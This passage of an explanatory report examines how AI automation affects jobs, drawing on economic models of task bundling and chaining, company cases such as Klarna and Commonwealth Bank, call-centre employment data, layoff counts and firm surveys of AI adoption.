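A tripling would hardly affect this firm, but a tenfold rise would make automation too expensive for many smaller ones. It would also hurt companies whose AI bills already rival their payroll, which would presumably drop their least valuable uses first. Such a rise could be temporary. If the cost of a given level of performance then resumed falling 13-fold a year, it would return to today's level in about 11 months. At the twofold rate, that would take more than three years.

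## Why can a firm automate many tasks and still need the worker?

Even when AI does a task for less than a worker costs, a firm may find it hard to cut its payroll. AI tends to take over part of each worker's week, and firms mostly employ people for the full week.

Suppose a small firm has three full-time employees and AI saves each of them 30% of their time. At the US average of $54 an hour, a full-time employee costs about $112,000 a year, so the time saved is worth about $101,000. If the three are a bookkeeper, a receptionist and a salesperson, each still has 28 hours of work a week that the others can't do, so the firm saves nothing on payroll unless somebody goes part-time. If all three do the same job, 84 hours of work remain each week, four more than two people can do in 40-hour weeks. The firm could cut one job if the other two employees worked 42 hours each, but nobody would be left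 to cover for illness or holidays.

In a firm of a hundred people, the same saving leaves 70 posts' worth of work. The number of posts the firm can cut depends on how many people are able to do each other's work:

| How the hundred people divide up | Posts' worth of work left in each group | People still needed | Posts cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different jobs | 0.7 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 pairs | 1.4 | 100 | 0 |
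| 20 groups of five | 3.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 groups of ten | 7 | 70 | 30 |
| One group of a hundred | 70 | 70 | 30 |

A call centre is close to the bottom row, and an office full of specialists is closer to the top. Even the call centre can shrink from 100 people to 70 without dismissing anyone. If 10% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, this takes a little over three years.

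### Why firms don't simply regroup the work

The office of specialists could try to combine the leftover work into fewer jobs, but some tasks are hard to separate from the person who does them. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of expense claims, which most professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split up the job, as well as on which tasks AI can do. Radiology has not been split up. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but notes on a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describe radiology as one of the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring.

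Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, put this trade-off into a formula. A worker's wage has to reflect every skill the job requires, so a university pays a professor's rate even for the minutes spent wiping the board. Giving that chore to someone cheaper would mean stopping the lecture to find them and tell them what to do. The cost of a job is therefore

total skill required × (time spent working + time spent handing the work on)

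In Demirer and colleagues' example with three tasks, giving each task to its own specialist would cost 9 units if handing work over took no time. With realistic hand-offs it costs 18.5, and giving the first two tasks to one person is cheapest, at 18. AI could lead firms to combine tasks, because it lowers the skill a broad job requires, or to split them, because it can write the notes that one worker passes to the next. The researchers don't predict which effect will be larger.

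### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who had earlier warned of job losses, was more hopeful about automation. He suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, and that part could grow to fill the day. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans explains when this might happen. A lawyer who no longer reads routine documents can spend the time on strategy, and if good strategy makes the whole case more valuable, the lawyer becomes more valuable too.

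The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, every task has to go well for the result to be worth much, so the qualities of the tasks multiply:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (aleximas) describes a version in which the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it.

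Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If each quality starts at 1, output is also 1. If AI takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three. The quality of each of those rises to 1.33, and output rises to about 2.37. Even if the AI did its task only 42% as well as the worker did, output would still be about 1.

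| Tasks done by AI | Output if AI's quality is 1 | Output if AI's quality is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 (no worker) | 1 | 16 |

In the right-hand column, AI is twice as good at every task as the worker was, yet keeping the worker on the last task doubles output. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think exposure scores, which simply add up the tasks AI can do, overstate displacement in jobs where the tasks depend on each other.

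The size of these gains depends heavily on quality rising in proportion to the time spent on a task. A lawyer who spends four times as long on strategy probably doesn't give advice that is four times as good. If quality rose only with the square root of time, handing three tasks to an AI of quality 1 would double output instead of quadrupling it. The argument is also weaker for jobs whose tasks don't depend on each other. For example, a clerk who processes invoices and answers the telephone can do one badly without spoiling the other.

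Some evidence from firms suggests that this kind of reallocation happens. Hampole and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that higher average exposure to AI reduced firms' demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it. Workers can move their effort to their remaining tasks when AI takes over one of them, but they have no obvious place to move it when AI speeds up everything a little.

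### Why AI takes over runs of adjacent steps

Whether AI takes over a step can also depend on the steps around it. Each time AI hands work back to a person, the person has to check it. Demirer and colleagues point out that if AI does several steps in a row, someone needs to check only the final result. They call such a run a chain. A data scientist might decide what question to ask, let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check the report and present it. The expected human time on a chain is

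time to check the final result ÷ probability that every step succeeds

Their numbers for a three-step example, read here as minutes, show how much this can matter:

| Step | Done by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected checking time if AI does only this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are faster by hand and only the third is faster with AI, and the job takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds about 26% of the time. The person then spends four minutes checking each of roughly four attempts, or 15.6 minutes in all. AI does step 2, even though it does it badly, because interrupting the chain would take more time than the extra failures.

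The example is optimistic because it treats attempts as independent, as the earlier calculation of retry costs did. It also assumes that checking the report takes no longer when AI also chose the data, although a well-written report can easily hide a bad choice of data. Demirer and colleagues note that even if longer chains take longer to check, they still save time as long as the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately.

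Chaining also means that a few difficult steps can keep a person doing a whole job, if they fall between the easier ones. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the steps alternate, it is quickest for a person to do all four, which takes 28 minutes. When the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. The job's exposure score would be the same in both cases.

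To see whether firms use AI this way, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's task lists with data on what people use Claude for. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model work it out. Tasks that people gave to AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. After the researchers accounted for differences between types of occupation or task, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the one immediately before or after. That is a sizeable difference, since AI did only about 13% of tasks overall.

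They also looked at 525 groups of business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. Where the exposed steps were more scattered, AI did a smaller share of the work. Across O\*NET occupations the effect was too small to detect, possibly because the order of their tasks was a guess. All these results are correlations, and with an average length of 1.45 steps, most chains are only one or two steps long.

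### When cheaper output creates more work

Even if each worker produces far more, a firm may keep all its staff because it sells more. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose each worker's output is multiplied by *g*, the price falls to 1/*g* of what it was, and the elasticity *ε* stays constant. Sales then grow by a factor of *g*^*ε*, and

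staff needed afterwards ÷ staff before = *g*^(*ε* − 1)

Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For a business with 100 workers whose output per worker doubles, the results are:

| Elasticity | Sales after the price halves | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 71 |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as high | 141 |

This is the most favourable case for workers, because it assumes labour is the only cost and customers get the whole saving. If labour is half the price and other costs don't change, doubling output per worker cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54% and the business needs 77 of its 100 workers. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for the business to keep them all. If the owners keep the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, so demand doesn't grow.

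A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its whole industry, because it can win customers from competitors by cutting its price. So its staff may keep their jobs while competitors' staff lose theirs. Gans mentions bank tellers as a case where demand grew as the job changed after cash machines spread.

### Which part of the job goes

After automating many of a job's tasks, a firm may still need a worker, but not necessarily the one it has now. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two jobs in which computers took over much of the routine work. For accounting clerks, computers mostly took over the easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that required training. For inventory clerks, they took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking shelves.

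| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They argue that when automation removes a job's easy tasks, fewer people can do the work that remains, so pay rises and employment falls. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

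Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new, and measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18% rise in pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in expertise went with about 5% lower employment over a decade, relative to other occupations. Separately from changes in expertise, a 10% increase in the number of tasks in an occupation went with a 14% increase in employment.

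Autor and Thompson assume that demand is elastic, so higher productivity alone never reduces employment in their model, a weakness that matters when applying the study to AI. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because firms needed only so much accounting. The pay results are more reliable, and they suggest that automation can lower the pay of people who keep their jobs if it takes over the part of the work that few others could do.

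### How the protection can end

All of these mechanisms protect the worker only while AI can't do the rest of the job. In the four-task example, the worker doubles the firm's output when AI's quality is 2. If AI's quality rises to 5, output is 500 with the worker on the last task and 625 without the worker, because even a full day's attention gives the worker a quality of only 4.

The incentive to automate can also jump at the last task. aleximas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. At that price, a firm with one worker at each of 100 sites, each doing 20 tasks, would save no pay by automating any of the first 19, because every site would still need its worker. Automating the last task would remove all 100 jobs, saving $11.2 million a year in pay and recovering the cost in under 11 months. A commenter on the post concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable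 until they suddenly lost that value. At a call centre with interchangeable staff, by contrast, jobs would disappear gradually as each task was automated.

By this reasoning, jobs built around a single task are at greater risk than their exposure scores imply. Roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and on long routes other people often do the loading and logistics. If trucks can drive themselves reliably, little of the long-haul driver's job remains. A management consultant is more exposed to language models, but the job includes many other tasks.

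Steady improvements in AI can produce the same kind of jump. Demirer and colleagues describe a two-step job that takes 14 minutes by hand, in which AI is much worse at one step than the other. As AI's success rate on the easier step rises from 50% to about 92%, the human time falls by less than four minutes. It then becomes worthwhile to let AI do both steps, and at a 99% success rate the person needs only about four and a half minutes. *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason for a delay. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, so people may keep doing work that AI could already do until AI can take over all the related tasks.

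Some jobs in Autor and Thompson's data lost this protection, although their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. Employment of telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators collapsed. Autor and Thompson attribute the collapse to automation and foreign trade.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a firm may also keep its most expert job intact while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A law firm, for example, might keep the partner who argues the case but stop hiring juniors to prepare the documents.

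## What happened at companies that replaced staff with AI?

A call centre should be one of the easiest places to turn saved time into fewer jobs, because its staff can do each other's work. Most documented attempts to replace people with AI have been in customer service, and the best known is at the Swedish payments company Klarna.

### Klarna

Klarna launched an AI assistant for customer queries in February 2024. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which Klarna equated with the work of 700 full-time agents. That comes to about one conversation every three minutes per agent. Agents can often answer several chats at once, but at that rate most of the questions were still probably simple. By August, Klarna said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more (Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna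 says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024)).

In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off people who knew the business well. Klarna says customer satisfaction never dropped.

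Klarna kept its AI assistant, although newspapers often cite the company as a case of AI failing and people returning. The assistant was handling two thirds of all enquiries when the hiring began. Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna's accounts show a smaller saving. Klarna (2025) put the cost of customer service and operations at $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. Customer Experience Dive gives slightly lower figures of $50 million and $42 million. The number of active customers grew by 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 9%. The assistant was already running in the earlier quarter, so this comparison leaves out whatever Klarna saved in its first months. Klarna (2026) shows that costs have continued to rise, from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million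 in the second quarter of 2026. The $60 million is presumably Klarna's estimate of what it would otherwise have spent, which outsiders can't check.

The fall in Klarna's total workforce is much clearer, from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur attributes it to a hiring freeze and employees leaving voluntarily. Klarna (2026) reports that revenue grew by 104% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, while operating expenses fell by only 8%, partly because pay rose by 60%. If that is the average rise for the remaining staff, nearly halving the workforce reduced the payroll by less than a fifth.

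### What a customer contact costs

Few companies publish their cost per customer contact. The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* estimates that a call answered by a person costs $2 to $10 and that AI will cost "pennies". Klarna's figures allow a partial check of this rough estimate. If the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations every month and the $60 million is the total saving since its launch, Klarna saved about $1.25 per conversation. If the $60 million covers only one year, the saving was about $2.20. Both figures are near or below the bottom of the post's range, as expected for short written chats.

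The comparison also has to include the contacts that AI passes on to staff, which are usually the harder ones. As in the earlier calculations, the company pays for every AI attempt, and also for a person whenever the attempt fails. Suppose two thirds of a company's contacts are simple and cost $4 each when a person handles them, and the other third are difficult and cost $10, for an average of $6. The AI costs 10 cents a contact and resolves the simple ones first.

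| Share the AI resolves | Average cost if every contact took a person $6 | Average cost with simple and difficult contacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.10 | $6.10 |
| One third | $4.10 | $4.77 |
| Two thirds | $2.10 | $3.43 |
| 90% | $0.70 | $1.10 |

At Klarna's rate of two thirds, the company saves 43%, even though each AI attempt costs less than 2% of what a person would. If a supplier charged $1 a contact instead of 10 cents, the saving would be 28%. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, a range that includes both results.

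In customer service, unlike in the professional tasks in GDPval, the firm doesn't have to pay someone to review each answer. Customers find out whether the answer works and contact the company again if it doesn't. At 10 cents an attempt, a chatbot pays for itself if it resolves one simple contact in 40, however much time the other 39 customers waste. This helps explain why companies install chatbots that their customers dislike.

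The firm loses money if those customers leave. In the example, AI saves $2.57 per contact when it resolves two thirds of contacts. If losing a customer costs the company $300 in profit, one extra departure for every 117 contacts cancels the saving. Such losses may take months to appear, and they aren't recorded in the customer service budget.

### Other replacements and reversals

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. It said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted that it had not properly considered whether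 it still needed the jobs.

The bank has since cut jobs elsewhere. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reports that the bank denied moving that work overseas. The union called the latest redundancies among the bank's technology staff "savage" (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026)). Neither the reversal nor the later cuts show much about whether the telephone system eventually worked. The 2025 dispute does show how a bank can misjudge how many staff it needs when it counts the calls AI answers but not the calls that still come through to staff.

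The software company Salesforce reported a far larger replacement in September 2025, when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had stopped filling support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people into other jobs, such as sales. The company sells these AI agents, so Benioff's remark also promoted its own product.

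Reversals have also happened outside customer service. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reports that both Ford and Klarna brought workers back after AI fell short, in Ford's case in quality control. Rehiring can mean anything from restoring a whole department to adding a few specialists for cases AI can't handle, and Klarna's was closer to the latter.

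In other cases, AI's share of the responsibility is hard to tell. National Australia Bank plans to cut up to 2,500 jobs in Australia by mid-2027, and International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026) reports that it will put the savings into technology. The bank may be cutting some of those jobs because software can do the work and others to free up money for software. In November, members of parliament were due to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks about thousands of job cuts linked to both AI and offshoring (AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026)).

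### Which cases become public

These companies are not a fair sample of those that have tried to replace staff with AI. Companies publicise their successes, especially if they sell AI or want to impress investors. Klarna was preparing to list its shares when it made its boldest claims, and Leggett wondered how much of the reported saving was for show. Unions and journalists publicise embarrassing failures. Modest results get little publicity, such as a chatbot that answers a fifth of the questions and lets a manager leave two vacancies open.

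Suppose 1,000 companies try replacing staff with AI, and 100 do very well, 100 fail badly and 800 get modest results. If newspapers cover half of the extreme cases and one in a hundred of the others, they will publish 108 stories, only eight of them about modest results. Counting the stories also would not show whether successes outnumber failures, because the count depends on which kind of story editors prefer.

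Companies announce replacements on the day they make the cuts but may not reverse them until much later. Klarna took more than a year to start hiring again. Some of the replacements announced in 2026 will therefore look more successful now than they will in 2027. Surveys of firms and industry-wide employment figures avoid part of this problem.

### Employment in call centres

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters. From 2009 until then, it had never fallen year on year. The most recent drop was the steepest.

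The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. To check whether companies were cutting office jobs of every kind, Revelio Labs compared call-centre employment in middle-income countries with other office and administrative employment there. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while the other work has kept growing. AI is a plausible explanation for the gap, though customers' shift from phone calls to apps and websites could also have contributed.

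So far the decline has been slow, at around 2% a year, well within normal staff turnover. Of the people who change occupation in the middle-income countries, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines, one of the largest providers of outsourced customer service, appears to be an exception. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the sector nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. The industry association says its contact centres and other business services firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this growth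 with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that customer support jobs would be "totally gone".

The Philippine figures are more consistent with a global decline than they seem. The totals include back-office work such as bookkeeping as well as call centres. Growth also appears to have slowed. Nearly doubling the workforce in nine years takes growth of almost 8% a year, while 60,000 extra workers is only about 3% of 2 million. Some of the growth may also be work that moved from rich countries. Large US companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, and AI could make it easier to send that work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI helps with language. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

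Economists disagree about whether cheaper customer service would lead to more of it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, for example, points to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The LessWrong post argues instead that there is a fixed "lump" of calls. The second view seems closer to the truth for most support calls, because people rarely ring their bank more often when the bank's costs fall. Lower costs might still lead a company to offer telephone support for the first time, or to answer in more languages.

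### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the latest figures:

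| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts for which employers named AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Since 2023 the firm has attributed 214,218 cuts to AI. This year's total equals about one in every 1,100 US workers. AI's share has risen partly because other cuts have halved. Nearly half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%.

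The monthly numbers vary widely because they depend on a few large employers. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products in November and 15,790 in Ohio, the home state of Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. The company had just announced that it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly because of AI. That plan probably accounts for most of the cuts in both figures, and perhaps for much of November's AI total. If so, most of the jobs counted in November still exist, and some may never be cut.

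Nobody checks the employers' explanations. A company with weak sales, or one that hired too many people a few years ago, may prefer to attribute its job cuts to AI because investors take that as a sign of efficiency. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, as Meta's memo suggested it was doing. Some companies avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting staff and customers, so the count omits their cuts.

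An announcement is more convincing when it names the work that AI has taken over. Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast both recommend this test in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Outsiders can then check whether people are still doing that work, as the union did at Commonwealth Bank. They can also check whether the company is advertising similar jobs in another country. A plan that cuts a fixed percentage of all staff and mentions AI only in passing is weak evidence that AI can do the jobs being cut.

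Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss the jobs that companies never fill. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring in the US instead of raising unemployment. Klarna cut 2,600 jobs mainly by not replacing people who left, and a US company that shrank in the same way would barely appear in Challenger's figures.

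## How widely do firms use AI, and what do they say it has done to staffing?

Surveys of thousands of firms include the modest results that newspapers leave out. In the largest, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau covers 1.2 million businesses, contacting 200,000 of them every two weeks. In October 2026, about 23% of US firms with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

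That figure combines two sources. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest rounds of the survey for each size of firm, and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives the share of firms and employees in each size group.

| Employees in the firm | Firms using AI | Share of US firms | Share of US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
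| 1–49 | 21–24% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The 23% figure counts every firm equally. Weighting firms by number of employees raises it to about 34%, because more than half of employees work for the largest firms.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the rate was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. It then jumped to about 18%, mainly because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used "in any of its business functions". Allen calculates that the change raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not in the factory. An executive order led the Bureau to start asking about "Super Intelligence" on 19 October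 2026, and this new wording may again make the figures hard to compare over time.

AI use varies by industry as well as by firm size. In May 2026, the rate of use was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

### Why other surveys give much higher rates

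For late 2025 alone, published rates for the United States run from 12% to 78%.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Generative AI at work, daily | 12% |
| Firms, each counted equally | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | The same | 32% |
| Workers | Generative AI at work, at all | 41% |
| Firms in an Atlanta Fed panel, weighted by employees | Large language models | 54% |
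| The same panel, weighted by employees | Any AI technology | 78% |

Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, thinks the estimates differ mainly because some surveys count firms and others in effect count workers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Census Bureau's rate rises only from 18% to 32% when its staff weight it by employees, which is 14 points of a 60-point gap.

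Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics and older kinds of machine learning, so a firm with a ten-year-old fraud detector can count as an AI user. Limiting the list to language models lowers the adoption rate from 78% to 54%. Senior executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. Census respondents are not always as senior, and about one in ten answers "do not know". Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacts reply.

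The same problem affects comparisons between countries, so only rates from the same survey are safe to compare. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, gave executives in four countries a list like the Atlanta Fed's and found that 78% of firms used AI in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The World Bank's business survey found rates of 42.7% in the United States and 23.4% among registered firms in India, according to Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*. The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site, cites a European Commission briefing from October that puts the share at roughly three in ten enterprises in the European Union.

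### Firm size and fixed costs

The largest US firms are nearly twice as likely to use AI as those with fewer than 50 employees. A large fixed cost would produce this pattern, since big firms can spread it over more work. But big firms also have more departments where somebody might be using AI. If each department independently had a 5% chance of using it, 5% of firms with one department would report using AI, compared with about 40% of firms with ten, even if installation were free.

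The smallest firms don't fit the fixed-cost explanation. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more often (23.3%) than those with five to nine (21.1%). In the computer vision studies, more than 99.99% of firms were too small to justify building a system, but a chatbot subscription costs no more per person for a sole trader than for a bank.

Fixed costs show up more clearly in what firms buy. *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, uses responses from 734 senior financial executives to the CFO Survey, which the Atlanta and Richmond Feds run with Duke University. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. Large firms spent a larger share on their own hardware and software, which need a large volume of work to recoup their cost.

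### What executives say about jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In early 2024, 2.8% of respondents said AI had increased it and 2.6% said AI had reduced it. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% reported a decrease, and 95.7% reported no change. These percentages presumably cover only firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change in the first survey, when only about 5% of all firms used AI.

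*Firm Data on AI* covers a longer period and includes questions about the future. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. Panel members are unpaid, and staff verify US respondents' identities, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

| | Firms reporting no effect on employment in the past three years | Average effect, past three years | Average effect expected, next three years |
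|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | smaller |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | smaller |
| All four | over 90% | about 0 | −0.7% |

The expected 0.7% cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. Most executives (63%) expect no effect. Another 18% expect a cut of less than 5%, and 8% expect a larger one. UK executives who expect cuts think about two thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people.

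The averages are rough because executives chose between five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every cut above 5% as 7.5%. If the firms in that group cut 20% of their staff on average, the expected fall would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. A firm that plans to lose half its workforce gives the same answer as one that plans to lose 6%, so the survey is poorly suited to detecting the extreme outcomes that people worry about most.

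Baslandze and colleagues report that executives in the CFO Survey expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, in line with the US figure of 1.2% over three years. Large firms expected cuts, especially in finance and other highly skilled services, while small firms often expected to grow a little. Executives also expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028.

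*CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy Mercer, in which the vast majority of 825 top executives and 1,650 heads of human resources expected AI to cause layoffs at their companies within two years. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the difference may be largely one of wording. A company with 10,000 employees that expects to dismiss 20 of them would count in Mercer's total, even though those layoffs would lower its employment by only 0.2%.

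### How far to trust the forecasts

Executives in the US and UK panels have a good record of predicting their firms' employment a year ahead. Firms have also become better at predicting whether they will use AI. In 2023 they expected AI use to grow much faster than it did. In late 2025 just over 20% of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

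Predicting what AI will do to staffing over three years is harder. These executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and they answered before any 2026 models were released. Their views are also changing. In early 2025, UK executives expected a cut of 0.8%, and less than a year later they expected a cut of 1.4%. In the revised version of the paper that Orrell summarises, more than 40% of firms expect AI to raise or lower their employment, up from 37%, although the net effect over the past three years is still close to zero.

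Employees are more optimistic than their bosses about AI's effect on jobs. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US workers, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

### What stops firms from using AI

Cost was not the top obstacle to using AI in any of these surveys. Firms in the CFO Survey that had not invested in AI in 2025 mainly cited immature technology, untrained workers, privacy concerns and uncertainty about what AI can do. Data quality was the top obstacle in RSM's survey of businesses, and the executives PYMNTS questioned mostly blamed constraints inside their own firms.

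Many firms see no use for AI. When the Census Bureau first asked non-users for their reasons, in the winter of 2023–24, the most common was that AI did not apply to their business (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). Some of those firms have probably changed their minds since then.

These answers weaken the cost-based argument less than they seem to, because some of the complaints may reflect labor costs that few managers would describe as the price of AI. A manager who calls the technology immature may mean that someone would have to check everything it produces, and training workers takes paid time. The surveys do suggest that cheaper tokens alone would persuade few of the remaining firms to adopt AI, since hardly any of the leading complaints concern the price of computing.

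### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The best-known statistic about failed AI projects comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's NANDA project published in July 2025. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some stake in the report's conclusion that firms needed AI systems that learn and remember. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

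The 5% that succeeded were organisations that had put a specialised AI tool into use and seen a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. The report traced two kinds of tool through three stages:

| Share of organisations that | Specialised AI tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| looked into them | 60% | 80% |
| ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| put them into use successfully | 5% | 40% |

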